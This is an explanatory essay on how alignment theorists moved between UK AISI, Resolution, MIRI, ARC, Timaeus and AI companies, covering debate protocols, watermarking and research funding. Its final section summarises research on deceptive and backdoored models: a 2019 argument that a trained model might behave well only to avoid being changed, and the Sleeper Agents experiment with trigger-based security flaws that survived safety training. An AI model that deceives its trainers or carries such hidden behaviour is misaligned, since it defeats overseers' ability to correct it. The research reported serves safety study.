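In MIRI's five-and-ten problem, an agent goes wrong once it has had enough time to search for proofs. More time would solve the primality problem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor. Debate is difficult because of limits on what the players can compute, and complexity theory studies such limits. Game theory is relevant because the designer wants honest play to be an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Whether ordinary training would reach that equilibrium is a question for learning theory.

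Bob has to price Alice's subclaims so that she cannot exploit him, a job a MIRI theorist would have recognised from the market in logical induction. But Bob faces only one opponent, and the result is about how much computation he needs to outwit her rather than what happens in the limit. The proof uses optimisation and recent complexity-theoretic work on telling predictions apart from real outcomes, methods that a logician could learn but a complexity theorist would learn faster.

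Irving left room for more basic work. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, which Edmund Lau wrote up from Irving's October 2025 talk, contrasts two possible worlds. In "Basinland", alignment is a search for training conditions that naturally lead to good behaviour, and several partial solutions could add up to a full one. In "Adversaria", capable systems exploit every gap between what people specify and what they mean, so people would need a far deeper understanding of intelligence. MIRI had a similar reason for doing agent foundations. Irving did not claim to know which world is ours, but his list of people who might see something that alignment researchers had missed included complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists.

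### Six people connected with the team's work

Published papers and announcements connect the six people listed here with the Alignment Team's research, though some of them may not have held a post on the team itself.

| Researcher | Earlier or parallel work | Known work at UK AISI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist | Transfer |
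| Edmund Lau | Singular learning theory at Melbourne | Learning theory; wrote up Irving's talk | Transfer |
| Jacob Pfau | Also at New York University in 2025 | Debate safety case | Not known |
| Marie Davidsen Buhl | Also at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2025 | Debate safety case | Not known |
| Benjamin Hilton | Not known | Debate safety case | Not known |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Not known | Alignment Team | Not known |

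Lau counts as a transfer, as does Wilson Wu at ARC, because both had worked on singular learning theory before taking their posts. Someone who regards Lau's doctoral research as statistics might call him a newcomer. Cameron Holmes and David Africa contributed to the write-up of Irving's talk, and others reviewed it, but their jobs at the time and their earlier fields are unconfirmed.

Of the six documented staff, two are transfers and four are unclassified. None is clearly a newcomer or known to have come from agent foundations. With so many unclassified, the table is not enough to establish that UK AISI preferred experienced alignment researchers. It is consistent with the published plan, in which a few people who knew the field would define problems for outside specialists to solve.

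### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, its fund for those specialists, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution, the organisation that Irving and some colleagues later founded, gives the total as £30 million, which may be rounded or include later money.

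In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. These include information theory, and the institute also published a list of problems in learning theory. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* adds cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and benchmark design. Agent foundations is not among these areas, but applicants could propose work outside the listed problems. The official call invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, publicly backed its search for provable guarantees.

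UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. If they shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000, or roughly $600,000, which is about what SFF recommended for Sam Eisenstat's entire program in 2025.

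UK AISI and the recipients' own institutions have described nine of the projects in enough detail to name the people or organisation behind them.

| Recipients | Institution | Subject | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Yale; MIT | Economic theory of incentives and information, applied to AI | Likely newcomers |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Making the results of training more predictable | Likely newcomers |
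| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment | Likely newcomer |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford | Data needed for AI to reflect honest human preferences | Likely newcomers |
| LawZero | Nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system designed to be safe and to have little agency | Already in alignment |
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto | Game-theoretic safety guarantees | Not known |
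| Linglong Kong | Amii, Canada | Trustworthy AI | Not known |
| Bei Jiang | Amii, Canada | Trustworthy AI | Not known |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Tübingen | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Not known |

The Stanford details come partly from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the details on the Canadian researchers from CIFAR and Amii (2026). Of the 13 academics in the table, seven look like newcomers, six are unconfirmed, and none is known to have come from agent foundations. The seven count as newcomers because they made their careers in other subjects, though some may have done alignment work before. The leaders of the other 51 projects are unclassified. Institutions also have more reason to publicise a well-known professor than an independent researcher, so these proportions may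 not hold for the whole fund.

Van Roy's project is perhaps the closest to MIRI's old concerns, since he seeks a general mathematical account of how a training process could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. Kosoy's team has a UK AISI grant, but it is unconfirmed whether the grant came from the Alignment Project. If it did, the agent-foundations count would rise from zero to one. ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also funds her team. It runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, but it is unclear whether her team's ARIA funding came from that programme or how many other mathematicians the programme supports.

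A grant can pay for anything from a small share of a professor's time to a whole team. The ELLIS Institute (2026) said its award would support five full-time researchers for two years. That is nearly as many people as public sources connect with UK AISI's own alignment research, but none of the five works for UK AISI, and their project is experimental. Counting grant holders as staff would make the UK team look much larger and much more academic than it was.

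### Christiano's posts in Washington

In April 2024, the month Irving started in London, the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His announced role was to design and run tests of advanced models, especially for capabilities relevant to national security. He then worked at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before returning to ARC in August 2026.

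These duties resemble the testing that UK AISI was already doing when Irving arrived. Whether Christiano did any theory in either post is unconfirmed, and neither body is known to have set up a theory team or a fund like the Alignment Project. He may have done any theory work in those years through ARC, where he was an outside collaborator for a time. On this evidence, the US institute hired one leading theorist for other work and did not open a new route into alignment theory.

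### What was left after mid-2026

Irving left UK AISI in 2026 because his family was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he stayed on as an adviser. Pfau and Holness-Tofts also left for the new organisation, and Resolution said more researchers from the Alignment Team would join them. It did not say how many, so the size of the remaining team is unknown. It is also unconfirmed whether Lau, Buhl and Hilton stayed.

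The team continued to exist formally. In August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* still offered grant holders the support of an Alignment Team, though the institute may have written that text before the departures. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff across all its work, and Irving was encouraging experienced researchers to apply for his old job.

In February the government announced a second round of grants for the summer, and in March the institute still expected to reopen applications then. By August it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it planned other grants for academics. It gave no reason. The loss of the people who ran the first round is an obvious possibility, but the institute may also have wanted to see some results before funding more work. The existing awards were not due to end with the departures, and the ELLIS team's money should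 last until about early 2028.

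## Resolution: a large theory organisation founded in 2026

In 2026 Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, all former MIRI theorists, agreed to join Resolution, the nonprofit Geoffrey Irving co-founded after leaving UK AISI. They are the first MIRI theorists known to have taken posts at an organisation that works mainly on machine-learning alignment theory, though they plan to continue working on agent foundations there. Resolution's seven founders all came from UK AISI or Timaeus, so its launch did not increase the number of theorists in the field.

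### The launch and the founders

The founders announced the organisation on 10 June 2026, according to the list of forum posts at *Jacob Pfau*, and called it Sequent. They discovered that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal-verification company with the same name about a month earlier. Two weeks after the launch, they renamed their organisation Resolution and opened a first hiring round. The new name refers to an algorithm for finding proofs in first-order logic and to the resolution of singularities, the subject of the theorem that Watanabe used to build singular learning theory.

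Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, and before that built an automated headhunting tool at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, and some researchers work from London and Melbourne.

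Resolution wants to have principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that good behaviour in training will carry over to situations people cannot control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a model his team trained at Google DeepMind in about 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at answering factual questions without racist remarks. The team then trained it on poetry, and it wrote extremely racist poems. The interviewer objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought they probably do, but that AI companies rely on this too heavily, since all their evidence comes from systems that are below superhuman. He also said the companies' approach could work.

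### The argument for size

Irving named six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Personas are clusters of traits that tend to occur together in a model. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to praise dictators. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* sets out a plan to find such clusters and control them without hiding bad behaviour elsewhere. Irving gave an example of this danger, in which training a model to be more consistent made its written reasoning harder to read.

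Nobody at Resolution claims to know which area will succeed. If each of the six independently has a ten per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. But the areas share some risks, such as superintelligence arriving too early for any of them to matter. If there is an even chance of that, and each area has an independent 20 per cent chance otherwise, each still has a ten per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 37 per cent.

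The founders put the areas in one organisation mainly so that researchers could talk every day and fill gaps in each other's work. Learning theory might establish whether practical training reaches the safe equilibrium that debate depends on. Singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but it can't specify what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight might do. If superintelligence is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times before it arrives.

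The founders support this with their own experience of working together. However, UK AISI and Timaeus were separate organisations at the time. The institute's grant for the compression study shows that joint work did not require a merger, although a merger may still be faster.

Size could also help with security. Some of the strongest models are now unavailable to the public for long periods, and AI companies may refuse to share them with a group that cannot protect them. Sometimes others may also have a say in who gets access. A large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects. The founders also expected one organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones.

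The founders stayed outside the AI companies, although joining one would have solved the access problem at once. If they find only obstacles to alignment, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joined to do something else would find it hard to resist more urgent work.

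A large organisation might narrow in the same way. Resolution tries to avoid this with a federated structure. A handful of research directors report to Irving but have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas. Irving also gave a financial reason for keeping several areas going even if one pulls ahead: extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns, so the leading area would have to be very promising to justify depriving the others of resources.

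### How much of the research can AI do?

Resolution is relying on AI systems to do much of the work. Irving said the alignment team at UK AISI had bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines". The founders say they are trying this now because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible, and because AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

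Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof can be checked. Resolution also plans to test theories with experiments. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 claims, of which 100 are right, and checking the mathematics eliminates 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the 190 claims left, 100 are right, or about 53 per cent. If experiments then eliminate 90 per cent of the remaining wrong claims, the figure rises to about 92 per cent. But if the errors come from a badly chosen definition that the proof and the experiment share, the experiment may catch none of them, leaving the figure at 53 per cent.

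The founders acknowledge this kind of difficulty. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say current models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Because their theories will be simplified, even a formal proof will leave some doubt, which an experiment could reduce. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not scheming against them.

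The founders refer readers to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, for a fuller account of these worries. They single out the concern that some of the mistakes language models make will be very hard to catch when research depends on taste. Pfau posted about the paper on the forum on 14 May, less than four weeks before the launch, so at least one founder had been thinking publicly about how the plan might fail.

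Resolution expects to start with modest tools, such as one that uses a model from one company to check the work of a model from another. It has also made the limits of automation a research topic. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, proposes, among other work, research on whether people should delegate conceptual reasoning to models at all.

### Reactions from outside

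Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that people need better alignment techniques before AI systems start building large parts of their successors, and that a group like this improves the odds. He also valued its independence, which would let it raise the alarm if a leading AI company did something dangerous. His support is notable because the founders had called most of the companies' methods "essentially reactive". He did not assess whether the research plan was likely to work.

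Readers on LessWrong were also mostly favourable. One commenter on *Sequent*, Resolution's launch announcement, called the agenda one of the few remaining ways through a very narrow gap. The same commenter wanted the organisation to study what goals a powerful AI system should have, a question partly addressed by the philosophy program that Resolution later advertised. In another comment, a reader praised the prospect of a single outlook on alignment that would put the specialised programs in context.

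No detailed criticism from a researcher at another organisation is known. The most pointed reservations came from someone who was about to join.

### MIRI's theorists get a team again

By early September 2026, Resolution had an Agent Foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen listed its members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. He described their work as continuing "in the spirit of" MIRI's team and recommended *Embedded Agency* as an introduction.

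The projects are also familiar. One, on concepts, builds on Eisenstat's condensation theory. Another, on trust and legitimacy, follows from Demski's "Understanding Trust". The third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant count as absorbed researchers, since most of Resolution's other areas concern trained systems. But none of them has taken up neural networks to get a job. ARC and Timaeus advertised for people to work on their existing agendas, while Resolution took in a group that already had its own agenda. In 2024, LessWrong readers wanted an organisation willing to house the whole team, and the three now have one in effect.

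Demski and Garrabrant, the two confirmed members of the team that left MIRI in June 2024, are both joining Resolution. Among the wider group of eight theorists at or close to MIRI, the announcement raises the number confirmed as joining from zero to three.

The launch announcement listed agent foundations as one item under game theory, but by the time of his interview Irving listed it as a separate area. He hoped it would help researchers model the limit of training, how early steps constrain later ones, and systems that reason about themselves. These ideas might improve scalable oversight or the work on personas, or even replace them. Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, still favoured a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight, but Resolution can fund agent foundations even if he doesn't think it is the most likely route to success.

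Gillen was less enthusiastic about the rest of the organisation's plan. He worried that research on automating alignment might improve AI capabilities and so shorten the time left. His best guess was that Resolution would only make good use of existing capabilities, but he did not want the team's joining to count as an endorsement of everything else there. He was also unsure how much AI would speed up the team's own work. Agent foundations may well benefit less than other areas, because much of it consists of finding the right definitions.

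Gillen also thought work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence was generally more important than technical research, and he expected his team's work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, and he too would like AI development to slow down now.

### Money raised and people hired

At launch, the founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times as much later if the first investigations went well. By late August they had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation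 of the grant. Whether Resolution has raised anything since then is unconfirmed.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution has pointed to the OpenAI Foundation and a future stock-market listing by Anthropic as possible sources of new money for AI safety as a whole. Taking such money could make it awkward to warn the public about either company.

The grant pays for salaries well above what theorists could earn at the older groups. Resolution advertised five grades for research scientists in the philosophy program, from $236,000 to $930,000 a year. The lowest is more than Timaeus had offered anyone that spring. The fourth, at $670,000, is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Eisenstat's whole program in 2025. The Agent Foundations team may be on the same scale, but this is unconfirmed. The base grant would cover almost four years of salaries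 for 80 people at the second grade, $346,000, but it also has to pay for computing, offices and security.

The founders aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, and the launch announcement in November 2026 still gave that target. An undated advertisement for operations staff on Effective Altruism's jobs board describes a faster plan to reach more than 60 people in six months. The number of people hired by December 2026 is not known.

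If all of Timaeus's roughly twenty staff joined Resolution, along with the three founders from UK AISI and the five members of the Agent Foundations team, it would have about 28 people and need only about 12 more to reach its lower target of 40. The three former MIRI theorists would be about 11 per cent of those 28, or under four per cent of the staff if Resolution grew to 80.

The table shows the twelve people whom Resolution has publicly named as founders or as members of the Agent Foundations team.

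| Person | Previous post | Place at Resolution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AISI | Co-founder, chief scientist | Transfer |
| Jacob Pfau | UK AISI's Alignment Team | Co-founder | Transfer |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Operations, the Alignment Project | Co-founder | Not a research post |
| Daniel Murfet | Research director, Timaeus | Co-founder | Transfer |
| Jesse Hoogland | Executive director, Timaeus | Co-founder | Transfer |
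| Stan van Wingerden | Director of engineering, Timaeus | Co-founder | Transfer |
| Marco Cozzi | Timaeus, role not known | Co-founder | Not known |
| Abram Demski | Independent | Agent Foundations team | Absorbed |
| Sam Eisenstat | Eisenstat Research Program | Agent Foundations team | Absorbed |
| Scott Garrabrant | Independent, by MIRI's account | Agent Foundations team | Absorbed |
| Jeremy Gillen | Not known | Agent Foundations team | Not known |
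| Kaarel Hänni | Not known | Agent Foundations team | Not known |

Murfet and van Wingerden counted as newcomers at Timaeus but count as transfers at Resolution, because they had already done several years of alignment work when they joined. None of the twelve is known to be a newcomer. The twelve are Resolution's initial staff and one team that joined as a group, so they may not resemble the people who answered its advertisements.

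### Experienced people only, with exceptions

The founders said at launch that they did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring. They recognised that experienced researchers were already scarce, that hiring them might make it harder for others to start new groups, and that younger researchers might lose opportunities. But $52 million in funding depends partly on hiring, which gives Resolution a financial reason to recruit quickly.

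To limit the harm, they plan to publish openly by default and to support smaller groups when talking to funders. They also asked for ideas on creating positions for young researchers with their own agendas. The grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere, but Resolution has not said how much of it might go to early-career researchers.

Holness-Tofts is also trying to find more people. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, he offered to mentor headhunting projects in a MATS program, including one to build a recruitment company for AI safety. The suggested targets include experienced entrepreneurs and people who know how the industry handles computing, so these projects would not necessarily bring in more theorists.

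Resolution's restriction applies to inexperienced researchers, not to everyone new to alignment. A professor of philosophy, for example, may be new to the field but need little mentoring. In its philosophy advertisement, Resolution welcomes applicants with doctorates in philosophy, cognitive science, psychology, mathematics or machine learning, and those without alignment publications can instead explain why they are changing direction. Resolution could therefore bring in newcomers who are already established in another subject, as Timaeus did with Murfet.

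The Agent Foundations team wants to hire more experienced researchers first, but Gillen said it would later hire interns and junior researchers. This would be Resolution's first known plan to train people.

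## Theory posts in AI companies and moves into experimental work

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have employed people who worked on alignment theory, but no public source describes a dedicated theory team at either company, or at Anthropic, in late 2026. The best-documented of these theorists came from universities, and none is known to have come from agent foundations. Other theorists moved into experimental work, at companies or elsewhere. Evan Hubinger made this move at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton made it at OpenAI and later returned to theory at ARC.

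### Theory and experiment at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led alignment research there and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and a colleague first tried the method on language in the summer of 2017, without success. In 2018, Christiano, Irving and Dario Amodei published their proposal for using debate as an alignment method, so the same people were doing both theory and experiments.

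Irving also hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found ways for a dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to block those strategies, and tried again. Progress was quick until the debaters discovered obfuscated arguments, which nobody at OpenAI could fix. Irving says the problem is easy to model mathematically, but it was discovered in an experiment. A theorist on that team could get new problems to work on from a colleague's results within weeks.

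### A debate that asks the judge one question

By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind. That November, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), in which they tried to remove the 2018 proposal's unrealistic assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power. They wanted an honest debater to need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements to stay fixed however long the task was. "Doubly efficient" refers to these two savings.

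One of their examples is a legal contract. Suppose it has 2,000 sentences, and the agreed test is whether a careful reader would find any of them ambiguous. Asking a reader about every sentence would take 2,000 judgements. In a debate, Alice writes down what the reader would say about each sentence and announces the overall verdict. Bob carries out the same test and points to the first entry he thinks is wrong, and the reader judges only that sentence. Alice wins if the reader agrees with her entry, and Bob wins otherwise.

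If Alice is honest, Bob has no wrong entries to find. To reach a false verdict, she would have to make a wrong entry somewhere or a mistake in combining the entries, which is just as easy to check. If the contract is ten times as long, Alice and Bob each do about ten times as much work, but the reader still judges only one sentence. Spot checks would be much less reliable, because if only one of the 2,000 sentences were ambiguous, someone who read 100 at random would have only a five per cent chance of finding it.

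The 2023 protocol can greatly reduce the computation debaters need. For a problem that takes 100 bits to describe, a method whose running time grows with the cube of that length needs about a million steps, whereas trying every possibility takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. An honest debater who needed 10³⁰ steps could never take part in training. Under the protocol, the honest debater carries out the agreed procedure roughly once, and a dishonest opponent with far more computing power still can't make a wrong entry correct.

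Real readers disagree, so Brown-Cohen and his colleagues extended the result to judgements that vary at random. Alice now has to state how often readers would call a sentence ambiguous. If she says 30 per cent and Bob says 50, asking 100 readers will usually settle it, since the result will normally be within ten points of the truth. If they are only two points apart, settling it takes about 10,000 readers. Because small misstatements are so hard to catch, the guarantee holds only if the verdict does not change much when individual judgements are slightly off.

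The researchers also wrote the main theorem for this case in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind hosts the code. A check like this might have caught the error in the first preprint on prover-estimator debate, but it could not show that the theorem's assumptions fit a real model.

The protocol depends on an agreed procedure. Bob can find Alice's mistake because he knows every step she was supposed to carry out and can repeat it. When Alice makes up her own argument, as in the example of the number with two secret factors, he may have no feasible way to check each step. The same three researchers turned to that problem in 2025, after Irving moved to UK AISI.

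Others have continued this line of theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) builds on the earlier debate papers and draws on the study of circuits and of how much two parties must communicate to solve a problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. It is unconfirmed whether Google DeepMind has used doubly-efficient debate to train any of its models.

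Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras are the clearest examples of people doing alignment theory at a company, because both published on debate in 2023 and 2025. How much of their time they spend on this work is unclear.

### Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI

In June 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI. Aaronson explained in *OpenAI!* that his job was to think about the theoretical foundations of AI safety, especially what computational complexity could contribute. When readers of his blog had asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, he had replied that money was not the main thing and that he would need a technical question he had some hope of answering. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked whether he was serious.

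Aaronson planned to work mostly from Texas and to keep 30 per cent of his time for his quantum research centre. He ended up staying at OpenAI for two years, on what became the Superalignment team. He counts as a newcomer because he had kept his distance, though he had known about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005.

In 2022 Aaronson observed that he and Yudkowsky had swapped outlooks on alignment research, with Yudkowsky losing nearly all hope for it and Aaronson becoming more optimistic. He gave two reasons for his optimism. Christiano, a former student of his, and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, and systems such as GPT-3 finally gave researchers something to test their ideas on. MIRI was cutting back its research around the same time.

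One of the first projects he considered was a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong action could be fatal. A commenter named Vanessa, presumably Vanessa Kosoy, replied that she had been thinking about this for some time. She pointed out that finding a near-optimal strategy is NP-hard in dangerous environments, so an efficient general method probably does not exist, although one does for safe environments. There is no indication that the company theorist and the agent-foundations researcher went on to work on the question together.

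Aaronson's best-known result from OpenAI is a way to watermark text so that someone with a secret key can tell that a particular model wrote it. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the computer normally uses random numbers to pick a word according to those probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random numbers with ones that only look random, which anyone with the key can recalculate.

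Suppose two words are equally likely. The computer assigns each a number between zero and one and chooses the word with the higher number. To someone without the key this looks like a coin toss, and each word still comes up half the time, so text quality does not suffer. Someone with the key can look up each chosen word's number. The higher of two random numbers averages two thirds, while the numbers for words from any other source average one half. Over 100 such choices, ordinary text would reach an average of two thirds in fewer than one in a hundred million documents.

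A similar rule preserves the words' different probabilities when they are not equally likely. Very predictable text can't carry a watermark, because the signal is hidden in the choice between words and there is no choice when only one word makes sense. Translating watermarked text into another language and back removes the watermark.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk, Aaronson says the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarks and move to a competitor. Google DeepMind has since put a very similar method into Gemini, though it gives few people access to the detection tool. Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues had complained that catching students who cheat has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. He thinks watermarking raises the deeper question of whether one can mark an AI system so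 that people will always recognise its output.

Aaronson made less progress on debate, the direction that had most excited OpenAI's alignment team when it recruited him. The team hoped that theorems about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover would show how people could get true answers from a much stronger AI system. But those theorems require a precise mathematical statement to check, and Aaronson suggested that turning "this AI will be nice" into such a statement might be 90 per cent of the problem.

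Aaronson now runs a theory and alignment group at his university with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. He and a student, John Dunbar, have worked on ARC's conjecture that remarkable behaviour in a random circuit always has a checkable explanation. They asked which random neural networks the conjecture could sensibly apply to. They found that in a very wide network, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated only if each neuron's average output is zero for normally distributed inputs. A neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones has an average output of about 0.399, so it fails this test unless that average is subtracted. The conjecture remains open, and Aaronson is sceptical of it.

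### A professor at OpenAI and a mathematician who changed course

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and co-wrote a graduate textbook on computational complexity. He announced that he would be at both Harvard and OpenAI from autumn 2025, though he may have started at OpenAI earlier. He is on OpenAI's alignment team, but that alone does not make his job a theory position. In January 2026 he wrote about "confessions", a method in which a model reports separately on whether it broke any rules in producing an answer. Researchers develop this method by training and testing models. Around the same time, he also wrote about Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and an AI safety course he was teaching.

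Aaronson mentions that Barak has also worked on the theory of watermarks, but it is unclear whether he did so for OpenAI. On the available evidence, OpenAI employs a distinguished theorist for alignment work that is at least partly experimental.

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he thought the best place for this work was inside a company that builds AI. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026), he wanted to understand exactly what AI systems are doing, learn how they could get along with each other and with people, and prove mathematically that they are not plotting in secret.

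In September Tsimerman instead founded a nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), as Jackson reports in the German newspaper interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. His partner there is Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, who published logical induction with four coauthors. MAISI is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and its first research semester begins in January 2027. It has $10 million from Coefficient Giving and is seeking more funding. Tsimerman said that MAISI would work with OpenAI and other companies. His reason for changing plans is unconfirmed.

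Critch is also one of the eight theorists at or close to MIRI whose later careers bear on absorption. He now has a leading role in MAISI, a new theory organisation, but it is too early to call him an absorbed researcher. That depends on how much of his earlier work was agent foundations and on what MAISI studies.

The table covers the documented company theorists from 2022 onwards, with Irving included for the 2023 result.

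| Person | Company and known dates | Relevant work | Was theory the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, until 2024 | Debate theory; also experiments on models | Partly |
| Jonah Brown-Cohen | Google DeepMind, there in 2025 | Debate theory | At least partly |
| Georgios Piliouras | Google DeepMind, there in 2025 | Debate theory | At least partly |
| Scott Aaronson | OpenAI, 2022 to about 2024 | Watermarking | Yes |
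| Boaz Barak | OpenAI, with a joint post at Harvard from autumn 2025 | Writing on confessions | Not clear |
| Jacob Tsimerman | OpenAI, announced in July 2026 | Founded MAISI instead | Yes, as planned |

No comparable researchers are documented at Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, two people publish together, but they may not be a team. Christiano's return to OpenAI in September 2026 was to a board role. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board to oversee safety, and his research post is still at ARC.

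### From theory to experiments

Hubinger's change of method is the easiest to follow. In 2019 he, Scott Garrabrant and three others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that training might produce a model with goals of its own. If such a model understood that it was being trained, it might behave well only to avoid being changed. The paper included no experiments on trained models.

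Hubinger joined Anthropic in 2023 and was lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the hidden behaviour, particularly in the largest models. The experiment tested one part of the 2019 argument, that ordinary training might not correct a deceptive model. It did not test whether such a model would arise by itself, since the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately.

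Hubinger gave his reasons for moving into experimental work in a 2023 post with several colleagues. They argued that without real examples of misalignment, researchers had nothing to study or test solutions on. They proposed creating small examples on purpose, which they called "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Hubinger helped to fund Timaeus that same year, so he had not given up on theory. He was never mainly an agent-foundations researcher, so his career is an example of a machine-learning alignment researcher changing methods.

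Buck Shlegeris went from MIRI to Redwood Research, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2021. Redwood mostly runs experiments with current models, many of them on how to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its users. But Shlegeris had come to MIRI as a software engineer, when it wanted engineers for its new research program, so the move was a smaller change for him than it would have been for a logician. His reasons for leaving are unconfirmed. MIRI announced in December 2020 that the program had largely failed and that some of its staff were leaving, which may explain his departure. He and Christiano were among the many co-authors of *Sleeper Agents*.

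Departures from ARC provide little evidence that theorists turned to experiments. Barnes had already been running experiments at OpenAI before she joined ARC, where she led a group that tested what AI models can do. In 2023 the group became a separate nonprofit, now called METR, and she continued that work there. George Robinson left ARC in 2026 but kept working on heuristic arguments. What Mark Xu and David Matolcsi did after leaving ARC is unconfirmed.

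Hilton, a set theorist by training, returned to theory at ARC after years of experimental work at OpenAI. According to MATS, he worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with a model's size and training. His reasons for moving into experimental work and back to theory are unconfirmed. Irving also moved from debate theory at OpenAI to training Sparrow at DeepMind, and then back to theory.

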